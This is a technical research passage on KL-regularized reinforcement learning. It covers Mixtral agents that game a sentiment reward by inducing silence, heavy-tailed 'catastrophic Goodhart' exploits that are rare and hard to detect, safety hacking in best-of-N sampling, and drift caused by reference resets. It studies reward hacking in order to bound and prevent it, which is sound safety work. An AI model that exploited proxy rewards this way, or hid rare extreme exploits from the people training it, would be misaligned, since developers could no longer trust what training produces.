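Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, an agent wrote the teacher's lines. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the agent's reference. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, or word fragments.

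The usual constant penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The experimenters therefore built a network that limits the total KL divergence over a conversation to a budget of 10 or 20 nats. They did three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

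The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier scores this as neutral, which gives a reward of 0.5. The agent with a budget of 20 nats used much of it on its first few messages. Staying silent after that used little more of the budget, because Mixtral tends to continue a pattern already established in the text. This agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. The agent with 10 nats kept the exchange silent only part of the time.

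GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's transcripts to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. When the experimenters doubled the conversation length but kept the same total budget, empty messages became more frequent with 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10. Divergence per token had fallen without bringing the behaviour closer to normal, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch total divergence instead.

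It is less clear that imitation was to blame. With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher keeps answering a student's worries with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations of this sort, so they infer that the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure it. A budget of 10 nats would also be loose with a perfect reference, as the one-in-a-million event showed. Silence is simple regardless of its reward, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's claim that reward-maximizing policies are simple. It does show that an agent can take a single early KL penalty to push a predictive model into a simple pattern, then continue the pattern with little further penalty.

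### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but changing the reference to an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probabilities of the demonstrator's actions. The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator ranks its candidate models of the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a set fraction of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

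Suppose two models of the help-desk staff remain plausible. In one, staff send customers to each of two departments half the time and never make false promises. In the other, they choose each department 49% of the time and make a false promise 2% of the time. The pessimistic imitator assigns 49% probability to each department and zero to the false promise, and asks for help the remaining 2% of the time.

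As long as the true demonstrator is among the models it keeps, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. An agent's density ratio to the imitator is then at least as large as its ratio to the demonstrator, for every action, and so

KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ demonstrator)

If the agent stays within a budget measured against the imitator, it also stays within that budget measured against the people. This corrects the direction of the guarantee, and because the argument applies to each action separately, a density-ratio bound carries over too. The programs that switch to maximizing the proxy after E also lose their influence. If the imitator keeps them, the minimum is still no higher than the demonstrator's probability, and if it drops them, they have no effect.

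Someone must be available to answer the agent's requests. In a new situation, the plausible models may disagree so much that almost no probability remains for any action. No policy then has a small divergence from the reference, so the agent must be free to decline to act. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking falls over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes is finite. That would allow, for example, a probability of 1/√t at step t, in which case the agent would make about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps and continue to make them indefinitely.

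The toy example is a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models of the agent's habits. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only about three steps in eight involve a client, so the imitator asked for help on around 4% of client requests. The guarantee also requires that the demonstrator's policy be in the model class, and that designers estimate that policy's prior weight and set the cutoff well below it.

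Nobody has shown how to do this with a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the set of plausible ones, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble could miss a plausible model. They also accept that such a cautious reference would hold back an agent that could otherwise do better than people.

### Extreme errors in the proxy

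A second failure does not require imitation. Suppose b is the trusted policy itself, and the proxy is the true reward plus an error. Suppose also that the proxy has a heavy tail under b, meaning that the chance of a proxy reward above x shrinks more slowly than exp(−kx) for every positive k. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the agent can then earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence from b arbitrarily close to zero.

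Their proof raises the chance of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and keeps the relative odds unchanged among rewards above t and among the rest. The added probability goes to rewards larger than t, so the average rises by at least about c. The table uses c = 10 and a base policy with an average reward of 1.5, under which the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for t of 1 or more. The last column gives the chi-squared divergence without the factor of one half that Huang and colleagues include in their penalty.

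| Threshold t | Chance under b | Chance under the agent | Agent's average proxy reward | KL from b, in nats | Chi-squared divergence from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 100 million |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 1 in 100 million | 16.5 | 0.0000004 | 100 billion |

The KL divergence is roughly the agent's chance of an extreme reward multiplied by the logarithm of how much that chance has grown. As t increases, the chance falls in proportion to 1/t and the logarithm rises far more slowly, so the product approaches zero. A larger c gives a larger average, but a high enough t still makes the divergence negligible.

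A penalty is no safer than a budget in this case. The exponential formula divides by Z, the average of exp(βr) under b, which is infinite for every positive β when the reward has a heavy tail. The objective is then unbounded at every penalty weight, so there is no optimal policy.

If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence does keep its average close to its average under b. The policies far down the table therefore earn large proxy rewards but almost no more true reward than b. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, although the agent in this result does about as well as b. It could do worse if the harm itself is heavy-tailed because, as a reply under the online post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out, KL divergence hardly restricts the expected value of anything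 with a heavy tail.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under a penalty, proxy reward and divergence both grow, and that true reward may grow with them. They are more worried about a cap on KL, or a penalty weight that developers adjust to hit a KL target. Once the proxy reward is large, an agent at its KL cap gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

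The agent behaves like b almost all the time, and the post at first called the difference impossible to detect from its actions. A commenter objected that the extreme rewards would have to come up during training, where they would stand out as outliers, and the post now calls detection "difficult". The remaining concern is that future training methods might let an agent work out such actions without ever taking them where people can see.

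The result is much better when the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent. If the true reward also has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes its average grow without limit. But independence rarely holds, and Kwa and colleagues show how much the result depends on it. In their example, an agent accepts only actions above a proxy threshold, much as a quantilizer does. The error is zero on average at every level of true reward, but it is noisy only for actions of middling quality, so almost all of the highest proxy scores go to middling actions with large positive errors. As the threshold rises, the average true reward falls back to b's. Independent heavy-tailed errors have the same effect when the true reward's tail is light enough. A quantilizer's cost bound still holds with heavy tails, but a smaller q may no longer help.

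### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, the larger reward model's scores were close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. It was unclear whether its scores on random strings of tokens were heavy-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. The chat model was so unlikely to write that sequence that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model. This would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

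So heavy tails probably do not explain why early RLHF models got worse when developers optimized them too hard. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward. They also warn that rewards from the outside world, such as trading profits, are often heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the mathematical problem, but it leaves a trading agent with no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

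Theory for learning with errors in the reward often excludes heavy-tailed errors by assumption. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), for example, proves guarantees for KL-penalized agents with light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails as an open problem.

### Divergences that react to extreme ratios

In the table above, the chi-squared divergence grows as the KL divergence vanishes. This makes it a natural replacement, and several papers from 2026 develop it or its relatives. The Rényi divergence of order α covers the whole range:

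D_α(π ‖ b) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σₐ b(a) [π(a)/b(a)]^α

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio. A higher order gives more weight to large ratios.

How extreme the proxy may be depends on the order. For chi-squared, write the gain in average reward as the average under b of (density ratio − 1) × (reward − its mean). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

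√(chi-squared divergence) × standard deviation of the reward under b

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a closely related inequality. The standard deviation in the table's example is 0.87, so a gain of 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. If the chance of a reward above t were 1/t² instead of 1/t³, the standard deviation would be infinite and no chi-squared budget would limit the gain. A similar inequality for divergences of order α requires |r|^(α/(α − 1)) to have a finite average.

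The next table sets each divergence to the same budget, ln 100, and compares the limits.

| Limit | Highest chance of an event that b causes once in a million decisions | What must be finite under b to limit proxy gains |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 38% | The average of exp(kr) for some k > 0 |
| Rényi, order 2 (chi-squared of 99) | 1.0% | The average of r² |
| Rényi, order 4 | 0.1% | The average of \|r\| to the power 4/3 |
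| Density ratio of 100 | 0.01% | The average of \|r\| |

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the gain in proxy reward when the reward's tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), for some positive K and θ. This allows heavy tails when θ is below 1. At a fixed Rényi budget, the bound rules out unlimited inflation of the proxy, which a fixed KL budget fails to do. The bound grows with the Rényi budget raised to the power 1/θ, so heavier tails weaken it. It does not fall to zero when the budget does, and it doesn't cover tails such as 1/t³, which shrink more slowly than any function of this form. It also doesn't limit changes in true reward.

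Their experiments are more direct evidence about quality. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on scores from a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. They created heavy tails artificially by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score first rose and then collapsed as training moved the policy away from its reference. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and then levelled off. They saw the same contrast without transforming the scores when they trained a policy to find nonsensical token sequences that a reward model overrates.

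Zhang and colleagues gave every penalty a weight of 1, which favours the higher orders. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, so the higher orders penalized the same change at least as strongly as KL did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the penalty's strength instead of its shape.

### Guarantees about the true reward

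To say something about true reward, a bound needs an assumption that ties it to the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the two are correlated on the states and actions that b visits. They define reward hacking as the case where optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward below b's. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the resulting bound. Let ρ be the correlation, measure both rewards in standard deviations under b, and let G be the gain in proxy reward. Then

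gain in true reward ≥ ρG − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − G²)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from b. The first term is the part of the true reward that the proxy predicts. The second is the worst that the unpredicted part can do, again by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

With a correlation of 0.6, an agent that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward at a chi-squared divergence of 1.25 is guaranteed at least 0.2 of true reward. If it needs a divergence of 2 to reach the same proxy reward, it may lose 0.2. The guarantee is best when the density ratio increases linearly with the proxy, because χ² then equals G² and the second term disappears. The chi-squared penalty that Huang and colleagues proposed produces this linear relationship, except for actions whose probability it sets to zero.

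The bound requires a proxy with finite variance and a known lower limit on the correlation. The policy must also never take an action in a state where b would never take it, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be there. In sequential problems, the divergence must compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, not just which actions they choose within a state. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a car beside a cliff, where a slightly higher chance of a sharp turn at each moment barely changes the choice of actions but soon changes where the car is. In their tests on traffic control, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and RLHF, a chi-squared penalty on these frequencies prevented reward hacking more reliably than the usual penalty on actions.

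Pessimism can also go into the reward instead of the penalty. In the experiments in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one, even though it moved far from its reference. A policy trained on an ordinary reward model needed the penalty. Here again, the method relies less on the reference and more on whatever makes the reward model pessimistic in the right places.

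### A better divergence cannot clean a bad reference

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a system with both problems. It is best-of-N sampling with a safety filter that discards some responses before the proxy ranks the rest. The effective reference is the distribution of responses that pass the filter, and a fraction κ of these are unsafe. Wachi and colleagues prove that any policy on the filtered responses with chi-squared divergence χ² from that reference returns an unsafe one with probability at most

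κ + √(χ² κ(1 − κ))

For κ = 1% and χ² = 1, the limit is 11%. A smaller divergence brings the limit closer to 1%, but only a better filter can bring it below 1%.

They tested this on 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with 256 responses to each from a 7-billion-parameter model. A separate classifier judged which responses were unsafe. With one reward model, the share of unsafe responses among those returned rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256, while a chi-squared method stayed closer to the starting rate. With another reward model, the share fell to 6.8%, and the chi-squared method did worse, at 8.7%. The second reward model ranked safe responses higher, so keeping the agent close to a reference that gave some unsafe responses preserved some of them.

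### The same failures with an optimized reference

The imitation problem comes from the choice of reference, and the heavy-tail problem from the choice of divergence. An optimized reference does not imitate trusted people, so it cannot inherit an imitator's mistakes, but it also does not restrain the behaviour that those mistakes let through. Cohen and colleagues' agents had to use most of their KL budget to become silent. Under a mutual-information cost, they could have been silent from the start without penalty, because a teacher who is always silent has zero mutual information.

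Heavy tails defeat an optimized reference at least as easily as a fixed one. Mutual information is never larger than the average KL divergence from a reference that ignores the state, so every policy within a KL budget for such a reference, including the policies in the heavy-tail table, is also within a mutual-information budget of the same size. That comparison can fail when the reference depends on the prompt, but if one action earns an extreme proxy reward on every prompt, always taking it still incurs no mutual-information penalty.

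Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the actions depend on the state. The state is a list of n independent scores, and the agent earns the score it picks. With probability 1/ln n it picks the highest, and otherwise it picks at random. Suppose the chance of a score above x is exp(−√x), which gives the scores a heavy tail and an average of 2. With a million scores, the agent earns about 17 on average, and its mutual information is 0.74 nats. With a trillion, it earns about 31 with 0.84 nats. As n grows, the average reward increases without limit, but the mutual information never exceeds 1 nat. The marginal policy picks every position equally often, so a fixed uniform reference would give the same penalty.

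Zhang and colleagues recover a bound by replacing the KL divergence in the mutual information with a Rényi divergence. The bound limits what an agent can gain by matching its choices to the state, but not what it can gain by taking the same overrated action in every state.

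## Experiments with learned references in simulated agents and people

Researchers have tested learned references on agents in grid worlds, on simulated robots, and on people pressing keys or moving their hands. The results show how well behaviour holds up when conditions change, how predictable it is, and how much effort it takes. In every experiment, the researchers judged performance by the same reward that the agents or people were trying to earn. They never trained an agent on a wrong reward and measured the harm, so the experiments give no direct evidence about policies like the false promise.

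### A running average of past actions

Wu and Sims added the mutual-information penalty to SARSA, an algorithm that learns from experience how much each action is worth in each state. Their version, MI-SARSA, starts with a uniform reference. After each step, it multiplies every action's reference probability p(a) by 1 − λ, where λ is a small number, and adds λ to the probability of the action just taken. It then subtracts a multiple of log[π(a|s)/p(a)] from that step's reward.

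If there are four actions, λ is 0.01, and the agent takes the same action a hundred times in a row, that action's reference probability rises from 25% to 73%, and the penalty for taking it with certainty falls from 1.39 nats to 0.32. With a fixed uniform reference, the penalty would stay at 1.39. The running average also weights each state by how often the agent visits it, a dependence that Leibfried and Grau-Moya's convergence proof assumed was absent.

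Wu and Sims tested the algorithm in two grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an 8-by-8 grid, the agent gains 10 for reaching a goal, loses 10 for falling into a hole, which ends the episode, and loses 1 for every step. In Cliff Walking, a 4-by-12 grid, it loses 1 for every step and 100 for stepping off a cliff. They varied the penalty weight from 0 to 5 and used 50 random seeds. They trained each agent for 1,000 episodes, then measured its average return (total reward per episode) over another 100.

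In both worlds, agents with a stronger penalty on mutual information had lower mutual information and earned less reward. They still adapted their actions to their position where mistakes would lose them a lot of reward, such as near the holes and on the narrow safe path above the cliff. As in the emergency-stop example, the reward favored this adaptation, because Wu and Sims had included penalties for the holes and the cliff.

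Return is a poor measure of accidents. In Frozen Lake, an agent that falls into a hole after 14 steps gets about the same return (−24) as one that reaches the goal after 34 steps. Wu and Sims report returns but don't report how often agents fell, so their results don't show whether the simpler agents fell more often or just took longer.

Frozen Lake could test a wrong reward if the designers left out the penalty for holes but falling into one still ended the episode. The goal is 14 moves from the start, so a perfect run earns about −4, and jumping into a hole five moves away earns −5. An agent that usually needs 16 moves or more to reach the goal would do better to jump. Researchers could count falls with a learned reference and with a fixed reference taken from a careful walker to test directly what each reference protects.

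### Smaller drops after a switch

Wu and Sims also tested how the agents coped when their world changed. Each agent trained for 100 episodes in each of 20 versions of a world. The holes moved between versions of Frozen Lake, and the new versions of Cliff Walking had three monsters in random places. For each switch, the researchers compared the average return over the first 20 episodes in the new version with the average over the last 20 in the old one.

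Agents with little or no penalty lost return each time the layout changed, because they had fitted their behaviour closely to the previous one. A stronger penalty made the drop smaller. At the highest penalty weights, return sometimes rose after a change, which Wu and Sims attribute to agents learning slowly and still improving when the layout changed. The final return in each version fell steadily as the penalty grew.

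A smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean better performance in the new world. An agent that averages −60 both before and after a switch has no drop, but it performs worse throughout than one that falls from −20 to −40. Wu and Sims also compared different weights on one penalty rather than different references, so a penalty for departing from a fixed uniform reference might produce the same pattern.

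### Learned and uniform references in simulated robots

Leibfried and Grau-Moya had made that comparison in 2019. Their algorithm, MIRACLE, learns its reference by training a network to reproduce the agent's recent actions. They compared it with soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that rewards randomness and so in effect has a fixed uniform reference. Everything else, including the penalty weight, was the same. They ran each algorithm ten times on eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, ranging from balancing a pendulum to controlling a humanoid.

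MIRACLE did consistently better on the simpler tasks but had mixed results on the harder ones. It was clearly ahead in five of the eight tasks when scored by the best average return reached so far in training, with the largest lead in Ant, where a four-legged robot learns to walk. That score can never go down, so it doesn't show when performance collapses. In one of the ten Ant runs, return began to fall sharply after 800,000 to 900,000 steps. Leibfried and Grau-Moya warn that a learned reference keeps the agent near its past actions, which may not be the best ones.

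The comparison isolates the effect of learning the reference, but its fixed reference was not a trusted policy. It moved the robot's joints uniformly at random, which is not a model of safe behaviour. The results are therefore evidence about how quickly agents learn, but not about what a developer would lose by replacing a trusted reference with a learned one.

In *Deep RL With Information Constrained Policies*, Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the robot's surroundings change. Their Capacity-Limited Actor-Critic keeps a running mean and variance of its actions and uses the normal distribution with that mean and variance as its reference. They compared it with soft actor-critic and with a version of their algorithm whose penalty faded during training.

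The first test used a chain of five states. The agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and its chance of moving on depends on how far that number is from a hidden one. Every 50,000 steps, the experimenters drew new hidden numbers from the same distribution, centred near 0.29. The capacity-limited agents did worse immediately after a change but improved quickly and came close to the best possible return. Wu and Sims later found that a stronger penalty instead reduced the initial drop in performance and lowered its final level, so the benefit evidently depends on the task.

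Malloy and colleagues say they designed the chain to bring out differences between the methods. Because the hidden numbers always cluster in the same place, an average of past actions is a good first guess after every change. They did not test a fixed reference centred on 0.29, which might have helped just as much.

In the second test, agents trained to balance a double pendulum or walk as the Ant robot had to perform with friction, body mass, applied force and gravity changed by up to 5% in one condition and by 5% to 10% in another. The capacity-limited agents kept their high returns, while the other two kinds lost a good deal, especially in the Ant task. The agents whose penalty had faded also did worse, which suggests that the benefit comes from simpler final behaviour and not just better early exploration. However, the changes in physics were small, and only eight agents per method learned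 the Ant task.

### Compressing what the agent observes

A related method has produced the most striking robustness results, but it does not use the agent's average action as its reference. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, penalize the information an agent takes from its whole sequence of observations. The agent turns each observation s into an internal summary z and chooses its action from that. A learned model m predicts each summary from the previous summary and action. The penalty at time t is proportional to

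log φ(zₜ|sₜ) − log m(zₜ|zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where φ is the distribution from which the agent draws its summary. Information that the agent could have predicted therefore incurs no penalty.

A walking robot that alternates its left and right legs has 1 bit of mutual information between state and action, because the state determines which leg moves and each leg moves half the time. With the predictive reference, the same gait has almost no penalty, because each step can be predicted from the one before. Results for the predictive reference therefore don't automatically apply to a penalty on I(S;A).

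In a simulated walking task, at 0.3 bits per observation, the method earned a return of 3,562. A version that compressed observations using a recurrent network, which has memory, earned 1,978. Methods that compressed each observation separately earned about 530.

Eysenbach and colleagues then disturbed the trained agents in several ways:

- They withheld observations at random. All the methods did about equally well with none missing, but the new method did better as more went missing.
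- They let an adversary disturb the Ant robot. Agents that used 3 bits or more per observation flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright.
- They made the robot heavier or the ground more slippery. The compressed agents again kept more of their return than an uncompressed one.

They also prove that an agent that relies on its own predictions instead of new observations loses at most a fraction √(C/2) of the highest possible return, where C is the information it normally uses per episode, in nats. The bound no longer limits the loss once C reaches 2 nats, and an agent that uses 0.3 bits per observation passes that level after about ten observations. The evidence for robustness at the rates they tested is therefore experimental.

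Two driving simulations came closest to measuring caution that the reward did not specify. Agents were rewarded for driving fast without hitting other cars. Those with a tighter information limit overtook less often and left a longer gap to the car in front. They needed more information when another car was within 15 metres, so by staying more than 30 metres away they avoided having to watch it closely.

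This happened because close driving is hard to predict, and the effect would not extend to harm that is easy to predict. For example, a car that blocked an ambulance by driving at a constant speed would need very little information. Eysenbach and colleagues did not test such a case. They present compression as a simple way to gain some robustness, not the best way, and note that agents limited to few bits often get less reward on the tasks they train for.

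### People who choose between equally good keys

People's choices reveal a reference more directly. When two actions earn the same reward in a state, the odds of choosing one over the other equal the reference's odds for any β. People should choose the two equally often if the reference is uniform, but should prefer the one they take more often elsewhere if it is a learned average.

*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) used such ties to test 200 people online. Participants learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three images, usually with 2 seconds to respond.

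In one task, one of three images appeared 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. Each image had its own best key, and the two other keys were equally poor. Someone who answers almost perfectly presses the common image's key about 60% of the time and each of the others about 20%. If that average is the reference, people who make a mistake on a rare image should press the common image's key three times as often as the other wrong key. Participants favoured the common image's key, but the effect was small (0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two rare images). There was no such preference when all three images were equally common.

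The effect was larger in a task where one key was correct for every image and two of the images also had a second correct key. Participants preferred the shared key by about a third of a standard deviation, but they simplified their behaviour much less than they could have without losing reward. Pressing the shared key every time would have earned the maximum reward with zero mutual information, yet their mutual information was on average only slightly lower than in a comparison task where each image had its own key.

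The last task cut the time limit from 2 seconds to 1. Two of the three images shared a best key. With less time, participants' mutual information and reward both fell, and they pressed the shared key more often for the third image, where it was wrong. They mistakenly pressed the alternative key for the first two images as often as before. If time pressure had only made people careless, both kinds of mistake should have become more common.

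Participants with higher mutual information also took longer to respond, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67 across the tasks. Lai and Gershman suggest that this is because the brain reads out a compressed code one piece at a time, so choices further from the average take longer. Two standard learning models that don't penalize mutual information predicted the opposite relationship.

The model's fit was far from perfect. Most participants earned less than the best possible reward for their level of mutual information, and the data did not clearly distinguish between several versions of the model. A person's mutual information was moderately stable across tasks, but this could reflect either a limit on their ability or how much effort they chose to make.

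### A safe key that the experimenters provided

Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, gave people a choice similar to the earlier stock-reply examples. The task had six images and seven keys. Each image had its own best key, and the seventh key, which they call the safety action, earned a small reward for any image. Participants had 2, 1 or 0.5 seconds to respond and lost 1 point if they were late.

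With less time, participants used fewer different keys, earned less and chose the safety key more often, and the mutual information between images and key choices fell. An optimized reference predicts this shift, as it did with the stock reply. The safety key was safe only because the experimenters designed it that way, and they did not include a harmful key that paid a little for every image.

Low mutual information did not always lead people to the safety key. Thirteen people with low mutual information spread their presses over six or seven keys with little regard for the image, and earned less than they would have by always pressing the safety key.

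### Movements that drift toward repeated ones

Similar biases appear in movement. People who repeatedly reach in one direction tend to drift toward it when they later reach for something else. Deng and Haith (2024), in *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck*, derive this drift from the exponential formula. Suppose the loss from a reach in direction a toward a target in direction s is ½(s − a)², and the reference is a bell curve centred on the repeated direction s₀ with variance 1/ε. The average reach is then

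(βs + εs₀)/(β + ε)

so the drift is a fixed share, ε/(β + ε), of the angle between the target and the repeated direction.

If people control their weaker hand with less information, its β should be lower and its drift greater. Deng and Haith tested this on 28 people, who reached for seven targets with each hand. All the targets were equally common at first, but later the middle one appeared in 70% of trials. The drift grew by 7.2% of the target's angle from the middle for the weaker hand and 3.9% for the stronger one, or about 2.2 and 1.2 degrees for a target 30 degrees away.

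Deng and Haith also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 16 people made slow and fast reaches. Slow reaches drifted by about 3 degrees for a target 30 degrees from the centre, while fast ones did not drift. A fast reach leaves less time for correction, which they calculate multiplies the penalty for an initial error by 6.73. Multiplying β by 6.73 in the formula reduces the predicted drift from 3 degrees to about half a degree, close to the experimental result.

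Hurrying strengthened the bias in the key-pressing task but weakened it in the reaching task. The theory can explain both results, because a deadline leaves less time to process information, while a fast reach increases the loss from an error. But the second explanation requires a constant penalty per bit. Deng and Haith describe people as having a cap on mutual information, and under a cap, multiplying every loss by the same number would not change the best policy. If the theory is right, the reaching data therefore support a constant penalty per bit over a fixed cap.

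### Learned averages and fixed habits

To show that people use a learned average, an experiment has to rule out other reasons for repeating an action, such as a preference for one key. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* (2024) distinguishes perseveration, in which people repeat past responses whether or not it helps, from habit, which tends to depend more on the situation and on past rewards.

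Lai and Gershman assigned the keys at random, and the bias appeared only when one key was correct more often than the others, so an existing preference for a key doesn't explain it. Deng and Haith also accounted for existing preferences, by measuring each hand's reaches before making one target more common. In both experiments, people were responding to what they had learned during the session.

A learned average is harder to distinguish from a tendency to repeat the last action. Suppose a participant in the first key-pressing task answers correctly except for occasionally repeating the previous key. On a rare image, the previous key was the common image's key 60% of the time and the other wrong key 20% of the time. The mistakes again split three to one, as they would with a learned average. Lai and Gershman acknowledge that repetition effects may be present in their data.

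A better test, which neither study reports, would make the images or targets equally common again after training and measure how quickly the bias fades. A running average with λ at 0.01 would lose half its bias in about 69 actions, while a fixed habit would lose none. A tendency to repeat only the last action would stop favouring the old key almost immediately.

Whatever the mechanism, these biases matter for anyone who builds a fixed reference from records of human behaviour. If the people worked under time pressure, the records will contain too many of their usual actions and too few of the unusual ones that rare situations called for. A reference trained on those records would then assign a low probability to the right action in those rare situations.

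## Experiments that reset the reference during language-model training

Some language-model developers use reference resets during training. They start with the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, then later replace the reference with a copy of the current model and measure the penalty from that copy. Unlike an average over prompts, the copy keeps whatever the model has learned to do on each prompt, so the penalty drops to zero and starts to build up again.

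### Why developers reset the reference

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes one such method, prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). On tasks with checkable answers, training with a fixed reference tends to stall after a few hundred steps, because the penalty for accumulated divergence outweighs the reward signal. ProRL replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and clears the optimizer's memory of past gradients.

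NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) applies this method to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, coding, science questions and logic puzzles. The developers reset the reference when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving. Scores were falling at the end of the first of eight training stages, and they rose again after a reset with the other settings unchanged. This is fairly clean evidence that resets help, although clearing the optimizer at the same time may have contributed. Two later resets coincided with a doubling of the number of responses sampled per prompt, so their effect is harder to isolate.

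The penalty weight in that work was only 0.0001, which is a β of 10,000. Even with rewards between 0 and 1, the density-ratio bound is exp(10,000), so the original reference provided no useful guarantee even before the first reset. In the third stage, the model began repeating its answers without finishing, so the developers changed the reward to penalize unfinished responses.

Resets can also be automatic. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in the language of the question instead of in English. Their starting model still reasoned largely in English, so penalising departures from it slowed the change they wanted. They therefore reset the reference whenever the KL term exceeded 0.2. This makes sense when training is meant to correct the original reference's behaviour. But harmful drift large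 enough to trigger a reset would also become part of the new reference.

### Exactly solved rounds add up

Call the training between two resets a round, and suppose that each round reaches the exact solution for its reference. The first two rounds then give

π₁(a|s) ∝ b(a|s) exp(β r(s,a))

π₂(a|s) ∝ π₁(a|s) exp(β r(s,a)) ∝ b(a|s) exp(2β r(s,a))

The constants omitted here depend only on the prompt, so they do not affect the odds between responses. After k rounds the policy is

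πₖ(a|s) = b(a|s) exp(kβ r(s,a)) / Zₖ(s)

After k rounds, the policy is exactly the one that a single round from the original base b would produce with the penalty weight β divided by k. Ten rounds with a weight of 0.5 equal one round with a weight of 0.05. The influence of b fades as the rounds continue. In the limit, b determines only which responses are impossible and how the policy divides its probability among responses that tie for the highest reward.

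At the help desk, where a false promise earns a reward of 1.2 and the right department earns 1, a fixed reference with β = 2 holds the probability of the false promise at 2.6%. Resetting the reference each round raises that probability to 13% after five rounds, 52% after ten and 89% after fifteen. The density-ratio bound grows by a factor of 11 each round, reaching about 26 billion after ten.

A developer who monitors only the divergence from the current reference would miss most of this drift. Suppose the proxy rewards are normally distributed under b, and each round ends 0.2 nats from its own reference. The divergence from b then grows with the square of the number of rounds, so it reaches 20 nats after ten rounds, while the ten per-round divergences add up to only 2.

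Resets don't weaken the original guarantee if the developer sets a total β in advance and stops when it is reached. Fifty exact rounds at β = 0.1 give the same policy as a fixed reference at β = 5, so resetting just reaches the fixed-reference solution in small steps.

### Resets and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Resets differ from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm only in how they replace the reference. A reset copies the new policy for each prompt, while Blahut–Arimoto averages the new policy over prompts. With only one prompt, the average is the policy itself, so the two procedures are identical and the penalty vanishes, as it did for an agent with a single state.

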